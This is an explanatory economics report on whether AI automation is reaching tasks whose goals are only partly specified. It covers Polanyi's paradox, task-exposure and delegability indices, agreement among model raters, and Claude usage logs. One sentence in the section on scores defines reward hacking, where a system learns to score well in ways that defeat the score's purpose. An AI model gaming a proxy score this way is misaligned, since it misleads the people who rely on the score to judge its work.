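# Is AI automation moving into tasks whose goals cannot be precisely specified?

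## What it means to specify a task's goal

For most of its history, automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, depended on somebody writing down the steps in advance. Looms, payroll programs and welding robots all follow procedures set out by an engineer. In the 2020s companies also began to give work to AI agents. An agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system and choosing each step based on the last result. It is usually built around a language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Some of the work people give to agents has an exact measure of success, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests, but there is no such test for a good letter to shareholders or a sensible plan for entering a new market.

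Whether automation is moving into work like the letter and the plan affects whose jobs change and who has to check the results. It also matters for safety, since a machine can do everything its instructions state and still miss what the person wanted. Economists have argued about the limits of automation for decades, but mostly about whether people can state the *steps* of a task, which is a separate problem from stating its goal.

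### Routine work and Polanyi's paradox

The standard account comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Its first example of such a machine is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, record-keeping and calculation are all routine. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were classed as non-routine because nobody in 2003 could write the rules for them, though most adults do both without much thought. Legal writing, medical diagnosis, selling and managing people also counted as non-routine. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to make people more productive at these four tasks instead of replacing them.

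The division between routine and non-routine work helped predict which industries would use computers more. An industry with a share of routine work ten points higher than another's in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997, although routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. Between 1970 and 1998, the routine mental content of American work fell by 8.7 points on a percentile scale based on the jobs of 1960, while the non-routine content that involves directing, planning and dealing with people rose by 11.5 points.

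Autor and colleagues took their explanation of the boundary from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, Polanyi noted that people can recognise a familiar face among a thousand but cannot say how they do it. Autor applied the idea to automation in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, and it is still known as Polanyi's paradox. Computers had made the least progress in work that required tacit judgement, common sense or perception, because programmers cannot write instructions for something nobody can explain.

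People have long automated tasks by changing them until a machine could do them by following rules. Machines could not handle a jumble of parts, so engineers made the parts arrive in the same position every time. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work although they could neither verify a signature nor make conversation. Managers now do something similar with goals when they turn a vague aim into a target number.

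Polanyi's paradox is about procedure, though. The person who recognises a face knows perfectly well what a right answer would be.

### Four properties of a task

People who say that a task "cannot be specified" may be referring to any of four properties. A task has a *codifiable procedure* if people can write its steps down as rules that a machine or a novice could follow. It has a *specified goal* if people can state in advance what counts as success, completely enough to settle disputed cases. It has a *checkable outcome* if people or machines can tell whether the result is good, soon enough and without too much effort or expense. Its *latitude* is the number of consequential choices left to whoever does it. This report is about *loosely specified tasks*, whose goals people state only in part, so that whoever does the task must use judgement to fill in the rest.

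Five tasks show how far these properties can come apart.

| Task | Codifiable procedure | Specified goal | Checkable outcome | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling a bank statement | Yes: match each entry in the books to the bank's record, list the differences | Yes: an explanation for every difference | Yes, within minutes | Very little |
| Recognising a face | No | Yes: the right name | Yes, where a record of the person's identity exists | Almost none |
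| Proving a theorem | No general recipe for finding a proof | Yes: a valid derivation of the stated theorem | Yes: a program can check a formal proof step by step | Wide over the route, none over the destination |
| Drafting a chief executive's letter | Only for format and length | In part | Quickly, but by taste, and readers disagree | Fairly wide: tone, emphasis, what to leave out |
| Setting a marketing strategy | No | In part | Poorly: results come late and have many causes | Very wide |

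Automation has long covered tasks like handling bank statements. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, list this work among the codifiable procedures that used to fill an accounting clerk's day. Programmers translated those procedures into code as computers became cheap.

Face recognition breaks the link between the first property and the others. It has no codifiable procedure, which made it non-routine by the definition of 2003, yet anyone with a photograph and a record of whose photograph it is can mark an answer right or wrong. The theorem goes further in the same direction. Mathematicians may search for years without a method, and a proof-checking program can then verify the finished argument line by line, provided somebody has written it in a formal language. (Mathematicians also like a proof to explain something. The formal statement leaves that out, so even here the goal has a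 loose edge.)

For the letter, the difficulty lies in specifying the goal. The chief executive cannot say beforehand everything that would make it right, but can often tell on a first reading that it is wrong. Checking a draft is quick, but it depends on personal judgment, and two directors who disagree have no agreed standard to appeal to. A marketing strategy cannot be judged on a quick reading, and even next year's sales may not show whether it worked, because they may rise when a competitor fails. The firm can make the outcome checkable by setting a target, such as 20% more sign-ups by June. But that number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants, and it leaves out whether the new customers stay.

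Latitude differs from the other three because it depends so much on how one party hands the work to another. A drafter who receives a paragraph-by-paragraph outline has few choices to make, while one who is told only to "write something for the shareholders" has many, even if the letter is the same. A task with a clear goal can still be hard to hand over. Autor and Thompson note that most professionals file their own travel expense claims, and that handing over the whole task is difficult because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. A more precise definition of success would not give a helper that context.

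Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that for agents with broad agency the dividing line is now between measurable and non-measurable work, and that firms can industrialise any task they can reduce to a metric, however prestigious it used to be. The paper presents a theoretical model, not a count of tasks. Most usefully, it treats the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as separate quantities that can diverge. They suggest that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could verify those in seconds. A reader can likewise judge the chief executive's letter in a minute, but nobody can reduce it to a metric, which is a good reason to distinguish specified goals from checkable outcomes.

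### From written rules to examples and scores

Machine learning gets round Polanyi's paradox by having the computer work out the procedure. Take the face again. A developer collects many photographs, each with the name of the person in it. A neural network, which is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable weights, turns a photograph into a guess. The training program compares the guess with the name and shifts the weights a little, in whatever direction would have made the guess better. After enough rounds the weights amount to a working procedure that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, describe this as inferring the mapping from inputs to outputs, where earlier programmers had to supply the mapping themselves. The gains were fast. On ImageNet, a large collection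 of labelled pictures, error rates went from over 30% in 2010 to under 3% in 2017, when people made errors on roughly 5% of similar material, according to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*

Machine learning still requires developers to define what a right answer is. They have to specify the task, a measure of performance and the experience from which the system learns. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote that machine learning "works well when we can clearly describe the goals", even where nobody can define the best way of reaching them. They rightly saw this as a break with earlier automation, because developers now had to specify the goal rather than the steps.

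Developers can supply the goal as examples, but examples reflect the judgement of whoever labelled them. A system that learns from doctors' readings of skin photographs may learn the doctors' mistakes. Training on the results of later biopsies gave programs a better standard, and some then diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than doctors did. The two researchers warned that such ground truth can be hard to obtain for hiring decisions, legal cases and psychiatric diagnosis. An employer, for example, seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

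A goal can instead be specified with a score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. Nobody has to know the right move in advance. The board game Go suits this method almost perfectly because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. In some industrial tasks, a meter can provide the score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind neural network that cut the cost of cooling a data centre by 40% compared with the settings its engineers had chosen. Design can work in a similar way if engineers can list the properties they want and simulate the candidates. One program produced a heat exchanger that met its requirements for weight, strength and cooling rate better than any human design had.

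No simulator can predict how shareholders will react to a letter, and no list of the qualities it should have is complete. Language models can still write such letters because they have learned from an enormous number of human-written documents. Developers also train them on human ratings or on rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria for work that has no single right answer. These methods produce a score, but it is only a proxy for quality, and a system can learn to score well in ways that defeat the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

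In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought machine learning was unsuited to long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense and background knowledge. Agents now do a great deal of work that requires such reasoning. Machine learning still depends on examples or a score, as their account said, but developers have become much better at producing both.

### What "moving into" can mean

To say where automation is going, researchers need a list of what people do at work, and most use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations to 2,069 activities that different occupations share. Autor and Thompson (2026) use version 30.0, from 2025, in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as their earlier paper. A task statement in such a database names a piece of work but does not include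 how much of the goal an employer spells out, so researchers have to score the tasks for that separately.

Many of the scores that researchers attach to O*NET estimate exposure, which is how far AI could do a task or speed it up. A task can be exposed without AI being used for it. The 2018 scores, for instance, covered technical feasibility but not cost, law or how firms are organised. Exposure also doesn't necessarily lead to job loss, though Autor and Thompson complain in the slides that economists habitually treat the two as the same. Their 2025 paper gives a counterexample from two clerical jobs whose routine tasks were both well suited to computerisation. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real wages rose. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million,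 while their wages fell.

Delegating a task means handing it to an agent to carry out, rather than getting help while doing it oneself. For example, a manager delegates a letter by telling an agent to write and send it, but not by asking a chatbot for a better opening line.

The statement that automation is moving into loosely specified work can mean three things. It may mean that AI can now do such work to a useful standard. Researchers can test this claim about capability by giving AI systems the work and judging the results. It may mean that loosely specified tasks make up a growing share of what people hand over to AI. Supporting this claim about the mix of tasks requires records of actual use. Or it may mean that people leave AI more of the choices within tasks they were already handing over. The evidence for this claim about latitude is in the instructions people write and the approvals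 they stop requiring.

Any one of these can be true without the others. Systems may become good at strategy while firms keep using them for bank statements. The mix of tasks may shift because marketing departments buy subscriptions, even if the software's abilities stay the same. And a firm may give an agent more latitude on a task whose goal was already clear, for example by letting it post corrections to the accounts without asking first.

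Autor and colleagues faced a version of this problem in 2003. They separated the "extensive" margin, on which employment moves between occupations, from the "intensive" margin, on which the content of an occupation changes while its name stays the same. The intensive margin was harder to observe. They could follow employment from 1960 to 1998, but changes within occupations only from 1977 to 1991, by comparing two editions of the government's older dictionary of jobs. Shifts in tasks explained about 60% of the estimated rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and changes inside nominally identical occupations made up almost half of that effect. Records of AI use can hide the same sort of change. If an agent drafted the chief executive's letter for line-by-line approval last year, but writes and sends it this year, a log that sorts work by task will record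 both under the same entry.

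## Scoring how far tasks can be specified and checked

The main scores that researchers attach to occupational tasks measure properties such as whether work follows rules, how much freedom workers have, whether a computer could grade the result, or whether an agent could finish the job alone. None directly measures how completely people can state a task's goal, but they can still help locate loosely specified work if readers keep in mind what each one measures. Data entry rates as easy to automate on nearly all of them. Managers, whose work includes tasks such as writing the letter to shareholders, rank near the top on some and far down on others.

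### Rules, manuals and freedom to decide

The best-known score of whether work follows rules is routine task intensity. Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, gave each occupation one number for its routine content, one for its manual content and one for its abstract content, and combined them:

routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

The logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the score is high when an occupation has a lot of routine content relative to its manual and abstract content. In an invented example, a clerk's job with a routine input of 6, a manual input of 1 and an abstract input of 2 scores 1.79 − 0 − 0.69 = 1.10, while a manager's job with inputs of 2, 1 and 6 scores −1.10. Because the measure is relative, the clerk's score would fall if the job took on more planning, even if its routine tasks stayed the same.

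The score uses "routine" in the sense Autor, Levy and Murnane gave it in 2003, so it measures codifiable procedure, and only for an occupation as a whole. Acemoglu and Autor later used O*NET to build a set of indices that divides work into routine cognitive, routine manual and three non-routine kinds. *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) calls this set standard. Recognising a face and setting a marketing strategy both count as non-routine, although only the strategy has an unclear goal.

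O*NET also has two survey questions about workers' latitude. One is about how far the job lets workers "determine tasks, priorities, and goals", and the other is "How much decision making freedom, without supervision, does the job offer?" *Automotive Engineers*, an occupation profile on the careers website CareerFitter, reproduces both questions and gives the occupation 80% on the first and 75% on the second. The first question is about who sets the goals, not whether anyone can state them.

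These answers are of limited use for judging what people might leave to AI. Singulariki's *Freedom to Make Decisions* reports an average of 4.09 out of 5 across 894 occupations, which leaves little room at the top of the scale to tell occupations apart. Each occupation also gets a single rating, so a manager's expense claims and strategy work receive the same score. Finally, a company that lets an engineer make decisions without supervision may not let an AI agent do the same.

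Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, come closer to the question of goals. They split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller pieces and had language models rate each piece on a five-step scale of cognitive complexity, with separate scales for physical difficulty and regulation. Work at the lowest step needs no manual because what to do is obvious. At the second step, someone could write a complete procedure for a worker to follow. At the third, a manual can offer only guidelines, and the test is "Would two workers produce the same output?" The fourth step is for work that only a specialist can do, and the fifth is for work that creates new methods for others to follow.

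Asking whether two competent workers would produce the same result is a good quick test for a loosely specified task. Two competent drafters would write different letters to shareholders, and both could be fine. The scale's weakness is that it uses a single score for both whether a procedure can be written down and whether people agree on the result. Two people who know the same face will give the same name, but neither could write down how they recognized it, so face recognition has no clear place on the scale.

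Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga assume that the third step, contextual judgement, is within reach of current AI. On that basis, they estimate that 40.2% of American labour time goes to tasks that AI can reason about, that are purely digital, and that no professional standard or law bars AI from doing. Their estimate therefore includes tasks on which two good workers would differ.

### Tacit knowledge and the distance from human abilities

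Some newer scores include Polanyi's paradox as one of several components. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had three language models rate each of about 19,000 O*NET tasks 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria, where 2 is the most automatable. A task rates higher if many digital examples of it exist, if it requires little tacit knowledge, if the human brain has only a small advantage at it, and if trained professionals vary widely in their performance, on the theory that evolution has not optimised people for such tasks. The final score is the plain average of the four ratings.

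The prompt defines tacit knowledge as including skills that are "difficult to articulate or codify", which is Polanyi's idea. It also has the models consider whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of seniority, so the score mixes how hard a skill is to codify with how much experience it requires. These are different, since a new receptionist can recognise a regular visitor without being able to explain how, while a tax specialist may spend years learning rules that are all in print. In one worked example that does touch on goals, inspecting a venue against a customer's requirements gets a 0, partly because customers often leave those requirements underspecified and the inspector has to infer them.

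Schaal found that tasks with high marks on the other three criteria tend to get low marks for tacit knowledge. A task can get 2 on each of those three and 0 for tacit knowledge, and still average 1.5 out of 2. This probably helps explain why management is among the most exposed categories in the index, together with science and engineering, and why market research analysts are among the five most exposed occupations.

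A measure from the OECD (2026) gives nearly the opposite picture of managers. It compares the abilities of current AI with those that each occupation requires in nine domains, which Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists as language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The difference is the occupation's capability gap. The gap is smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and codifiable tasks, and largest for work that requires contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* reports a gap of 0.8 for office occupations, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. Chief executives are among the most protected.

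The two measures disagree partly because Schaal wanted to score what can be automated in principle, while the OECD measured how far work is from what today's systems can do. The OECD also scored whole occupations. A lawyer's job may be far from AI's abilities because it involves dealing with clients and appearing in court, even if AI drafts contracts well. The OECD's result is some evidence that AI is still closest to codifiable work, but weak evidence about any particular loosely specified task within a job.

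### Whether AI could learn the task from a score

The most detailed attempt to score whether outcomes can be checked is the RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built it in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* to show which jobs further training could reach. They used a language model to rate the 17,951 task statements in O*NET 30.0, which cover 894 occupations. The rating for each task is how feasible it would be to build a practice environment in software where an AI system could attempt the task, receive a reward and improve.

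A task that requires a body, such as laying bricks, gets a zero and no further marks. These tasks make up 43.9% of those scored. Every other task gets a mark from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, where 10 is always the most favourable for training.

| Dimension | What earns a 1 | What earns a 10 | Mean mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
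| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or physical | All the information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | Every instance is unique | Every instance has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of choices, each depending on earlier ones | A single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate and for each step | 5.9 |
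| Tool access | Complicated proprietary screens | Plain text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | Quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product that others can grade | 6.6 |

The means cover the 10,045 tasks that passed the gate and received all eight marks. Task variability and verification have the lowest means, so the most common obstacles to this kind of training are that instances of a task differ too much and that people cannot easily verify the results. Both are typical of loosely specified work.

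To get the index for a task, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink average the eight marks and stretch the result to run from 0 to 100:

index = (mean mark − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by each task's importance to the job. Data entry keyers score highest at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Order clerks, statistical assistants, travel agents, tax preparers, credit clerks, insurance claims clerks and data warehousing specialists complete the top ten, all above 70. At the bottom, 47 occupations score exactly zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons, housekeeping cleaners and floor sanders. They score zero because of the physical gate, regardless of how clear their goals are, and a dishwasher's goal of a clean plate is very clear.

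A high index doesn't show that anyone can check success, either. Suppose a task gets 2 for verification, because experts can barely agree on what a good result is, and 8 on the other seven dimensions. Its average is 7.25, so its index is 6.25 ÷ 9 × 100 = 69.4, far above the mean of 52.0 for tasks that pass the gate. A task that gets 10 for verification, because a program can check it completely, and 5 on everything else averages 5.625. Its index is 51.4, which is 18 points lower than the first task's.

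Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be perfectly verified but not simulated is no more suitable for training than one that can be perfectly simulated but not verified. This is a better argument for taking the lowest mark than for taking the average, because if failing one requirement can make training fail, seven good marks shouldn't make up for it. The first task would score 11.1 if only its lowest mark counted.

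Such lopsided tasks are probably uncommon, because the marks tend to rise and fall together. A single common factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight dimensions. For finding checkable work, the verification marks, which are part of the rating, are still a better guide than the index.

Even the verification marks combine two properties that matter here. A task can get a low mark because experts disagree about what counts as good, which is a problem with the goal, or because there is nothing to inspect, which is a problem with checking. The rating instructions also allow for methods that are plausible within five years, including grading by other AI systems and by rubrics, so a task may get a fairly good mark before anyone can reliably verify it.

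The instructions deal well with the fact that the same task can differ between occupations. The model receives the occupation along with the task, so it gives "draft written correspondence" a higher score for a legal secretary, who works from templates, than for a chief executive, whose letters carry more risk and require more judgement.

### Whether an agent could finish the job

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, October 2026) presents an Agent Delegability Index, which scores how much of a task a person could hand over to an AI agent. Two Anthropic language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, placed each of O*NET's 18,796 task statements at one of four levels. The ratings reflect what the AI agents publicly available that month could do, regardless of whether employers or the law would allow it.

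| Level | Who does what | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | A person does the task, and an agent cannot speed up any substantial part | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | A person does the task, with help from AI at each step | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | An agent completes substantial parts from a stated goal, but a person must do an essential step or review and correct the work | 47.6% |
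| Full delegation | An agent finishes the whole task as well as a competent worker would, given only the goal and access | 2.4% |

Of these scores, full delegation comes closest to testing whether a task's goal can be specified. An agent given only the goal and access can finish a task acceptably only if someone can state the goal well enough. Clerical workers have by far the largest share of work at full delegation. Managers have the largest share at partial delegation or above (81.8%), but very little at full delegation.

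The reverse inference fails, because a task can fall short of full delegation for reasons unrelated to its goal. The models could flag four barriers for each task:

- *Physical*: the task requires someone to be present or to handle things.
- *Accountability*: the law, a licence or liability requires a person to do the task or sign for it.
- *Trust*: the task depends on care, persuasion or trust in person.
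- *Access*: the task depends on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

None of the four flags marks a goal that people can state only in part. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño write that a task moves up the levels more easily if people can specify it as a goal, but they did not record this separately. For example, a model that puts a marketing strategy at partial delegation may flag access, because the agent cannot open the sales database, or trust, because somebody has to persuade the board. So nobody can use the published flags to count the tasks that stop at partial delegation because people can't fully specify the goal.

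The 47.6% could be misread in a similar way. When people partly delegate a loosely specified task, the agent may do only the well-specified parts, such as collecting competitors' prices while a person decides how to respond.

Full delegation also depends on task length, and is most likely for tasks that take a person about 11.8 minutes, although the same models estimated these times. Longer tasks combine several steps, and a single step that needs a person keeps the whole task at partial delegation.

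### Overlap with older exposure scores

Before the main round of ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered a prediction that the correlation between their index and older exposure scores would be between 0.40 and 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall exactly together. They wrote that anything above 0.80 would mean the index added little. The main comparison was with the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which count a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), these scores have become an empirical foundation of the debate about the future of work.

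Across occupations, the correlation between delegability and the older measure of exposure was 0.93. The occupations that an agent could take over are mostly those that a chatbot could already speed up, so ranking occupations by delegability gives almost the same order as ranking them by exposure. The ranking therefore cannot show that agents have opened up a new kind of work. The index does add a distinction between partial and full delegation, and it covers the barriers to delegation.

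The RL Feasibility Index helps to explain why such correlations are so high. Its correlation with the same exposure scores is 0.912 across all tasks. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out tasks that failed the physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.379, and the correlation with exposure labels that people had assigned in 2023 was slightly negative, at −0.102. Much of the agreement therefore comes from physical tasks, which both measures score low. Exposure measures how much time AI saves, while feasibility measures how easily AI could learn the work from a score, and the two differ considerably among desk jobs. Editors, writers, physicists and biochemists have high exposure but low feasibility, because their results are hard to verify or simulate.

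Rai (2026) makes a related criticism, finding that the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and another widely used index largely measure the cognitive content of jobs under another name. The same may well be true of delegability, though Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño do not report the correlation for desk work alone. Such scores do not have to agree closely. The task score in the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which is built differently, correlates with the 2023 scores at only 0.54 across tasks and 0.41 across occupations.

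Comparisons among desk jobs matter most for the question of loosely specified work. A score that mainly separates desk work from building-site work will give bookkeeping and strategy similar scores, because both are done at a desk.

### How far the raters agree

Nearly all the recent scores come from language models rating one-sentence task descriptions, so the scores depend heavily on which model is used. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the same instructions and O*NET tasks as *GPTs are GPTs*. The models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. Northwestern University's account of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, adds that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% as high risk.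 The models differed on accountants and chief executives, among other jobs.

Such differences can change a study's conclusion. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effects on the labour market county by county, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's.

Other scores look steadier. Schaal's three models had correlations of 0.60 to 0.81 with one another. For the RL Feasibility Index, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two more models and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and about 0.97 across occupations. But a correlation doesn't measure differences in the general level of scores, so it would still be perfect if one model rated every task ten points higher than another. One of the three models gave desk tasks an average of 59.6, against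 about 52 from the other two. The zeros from the physical gate also raise the correlations, since the models agreed on that gate for about 94% of tasks.

Haiku and Sonnet reached a kappa of 0.77 when rating tasks for the Agent Delegability Index. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and this version counts near misses as less serious than larger disagreements. The 0.77 sounds better than what Yin and colleagues found, but the two models gave exactly the same level for 67.5% of tasks, which is within the range of 57 to 73%. Haiku's ratings imply that 51.4% of the world's working time is at least partly delegable, while Sonnet's imply 35.3%. The published figure is 35.2% because Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower level whenever the models disagreed.

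The framing of the request affected the ratings almost as much as the choice of model did. When the instructions described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of the same 1,500 tasks that it rated as at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8%.

Only the delegability index comes with new human ratings, and these are limited. A group led by one of the index's two authors, with student raters, scored 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings matched the models' consensus exactly on 71% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.85. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so it is impossible to tell how much the raters disagreed with each other.

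The human raters put 50 of the 300 tasks at full delegation, but the models had put 42 of those 50 at partial delegation. Both ratings imply that an agent could do most of the work, but they differ on whether a person must still check it. The finding that full delegation is rare therefore depends heavily on how much checking a rater considers necessary, which a loosely specified goal leaves open.

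Better raters would not remove every difference between scores. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven models rate O*NET's tasks and then varied how much credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with image understanding or additional software. On the index they adjusted to match actual use of Claude, 8.6 million American workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if such tasks get no credit, and 45 million are if they get full credit. They call the amount of credit "a choice that no data can settle". Averaging over several models, as *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) does with eight, makes a score depend less on any single model but does not settle choices of this kind.

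These scores are best used for broad comparisons between kinds of work. Clerical desk work reliably scores as easier to hand over completely than managerial desk work. The evidence for a claim such as "35% of work is delegable" is much weaker.

### Why a score cannot show a shift

Each score records what raters thought feasible at one date. *GPTs are GPTs* reflects the language models of early 2023, though Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using its scores in 2026 to study employment. The delegability index is for October 2026. The difference between the two scores would not measure the change over that period, because they have different definitions, scales and raters.

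Yin and colleagues point out that repeating the 2023 exercise with a current model doesn't solve the problem either, because the rater changes along with the technology it rates. If the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.50, AI might have become more capable, or the new model might simply be a more generous rater. The spread from 0.14 to 0.51 among models rating the same tasks is large enough to hide a real change or create a false one.

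A proper comparison over time would need to use the same instructions and raters at each date and change only the description of the available technology. As a first step, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño gave their index a version number so that later releases can be compared with it, and Mouchel and colleagues designed theirs to produce dated releases that researchers can compare task by task. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga say that repeating their classification would cost less than $100.

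Even a good series of this kind would measure only capability, the first of the three meanings of "moving into", as raters judge it from a description. It would not show which tasks people hand over or how many choices they leave to an agent. Among other scores, the Agentic Adoption Index matches tasks to instruction files that people have published for agents, one codifiability score covers job advertisements, and another approach rates the execution of a task separately from its evaluation.

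The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argues in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that researchers cannot yet know whether exposure estimates are correct, because they cannot yet compare them with evidence. A partial comparison with actual use is possible, however. Mouchel and colleagues identified 1,288 tasks for which people had demonstrably used Claude, and their adjusted index rated 304 of them as having no meaningful exposure. Most of the 304 are mainly other kinds of work but include some drafting or documentation, which is the part people were using AI for.

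## Records of what people hand over to AI

AI companies log what people ask their systems to do, so they can study delegation directly rather than infer it from exposure scores. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their studies suggest that people hand over complete tasks more often than in late 2024 and increasingly use agents for things other than programming. The evidence that people are handing over work with looser goals is much weaker, because neither company has published a separate measure of how completely users state what they want.

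### Separating mix from latitude

Suppose researchers score every task in a log for latitude, from 1 to 5, and the average goes up over a year. People may have shifted towards tasks that leave more choices open, or they may be leaving more choices open within the same tasks. The two effects add up exactly to the total change:

change in average latitude = sum of (change in share × mean latitude) + sum of (mean share × change in latitude)

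Each sum runs over the task types, and each mean averages the earlier and later figures. An invented log with two task types shows how the calculation works.

| Task type | Share before | Share after | Latitude before | Latitude after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly specified, such as translating a document | 70% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Loosely specified, such as designing a website | 30% | 40% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
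| Average latitude | | | 2.10 | 2.60 |

The average rises by 0.50. The change in the mix of tasks accounts for (−0.10 × 1.65) + (0.10 × 3.65) = 0.20, which is evidence that people hand over more loosely specified work. The other 0.30 comes from change within tasks, since both types gained 0.3, and is evidence that people give the AI more latitude on the same work. Neither number measures how well the AI did the work.

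The split between changes in task mix and changes in latitude depends on how fine the log's task categories are, because coarse categories make changes in mix look like changes in latitude. If "marketing" is a single category, and people who used to ask for captions (latitude 2) now ask for whole campaigns (latitude 4), the latitude of marketing will appear to rise, even though nobody has given the AI more freedom on either captions or campaigns.

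### Complete tasks in the chat window

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each report, a language model reads a sample of conversations, matches them to O*NET tasks and assigns each conversation to one of five patterns. In a *directive* conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, Claude does the task and the user comes back with corrections. Anthropic counts these two patterns as automation and the other three as augmentation. In those three, the user learns about a subject, develops something with Claude over several rounds, or asks Claude to check the user's own work.

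Directive conversations rose from 27% of the total in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). Some of the change came from Anthropic's switch to a newer model for labeling conversations. Automation's share in August 2025 was 49% using the newer model and 45% using the older one. Directive use rose significantly with either model.

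Most of this rise seems to have happened within tasks. Appel and colleagues found it across a wide range of occupational categories and concluded that the mix of tasks had not driven it. The mix was actually moving away from some of the work whose goals are hardest to state. Management tasks fell from 5% of conversations to 3%, and business and financial tasks from 6% to 3%, while educational tasks rose from 9% to 12%. (These are shares of a growing total, so the number of management conversations may still have increased.)

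Directive use is a poor measure of how much people leave for AI to decide, because they can hand over an entire task while leaving almost nothing open. Anthropic gives "translate this document" as an example of a directive request, and translation is among the work that leaves Claude the fewest choices.

The trend towards automated use also stalled. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Index, found that in one week of February 2026, augmentation on the Claude.ai website was slightly higher than in November 2025. Automation fell sharply in traffic through the API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. The September 2025 edition had reported that 77% of API use was automated. The fall is hard to interpret because programming work was moving from the website to the API at the same time. Much of it came through Claude Code, Anthropic's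 programming agent, which splits a job into smaller requests that the Index labels as distinct tasks.

Over the same three months, users of the website gave Claude slightly more autonomy, on a measure that Anthropic (2026) had introduced in January's *Economic primitives*. The work got a little simpler. The time a person would have needed to do it alone fell by about two minutes, and the schooling reflected in people's requests fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations, with more questions about things like the weather and sports results. Autonomy rose while the automated share of use fell, which is another reason not to use one to measure the other.

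Changes in who uses Claude can also affect these averages. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to make directive requests and more likely to work over several rounds. If many new users arrive, the directive share can rise without anyone changing their habits. Appel and colleagues acknowledged that this could have contributed to the earlier rise.

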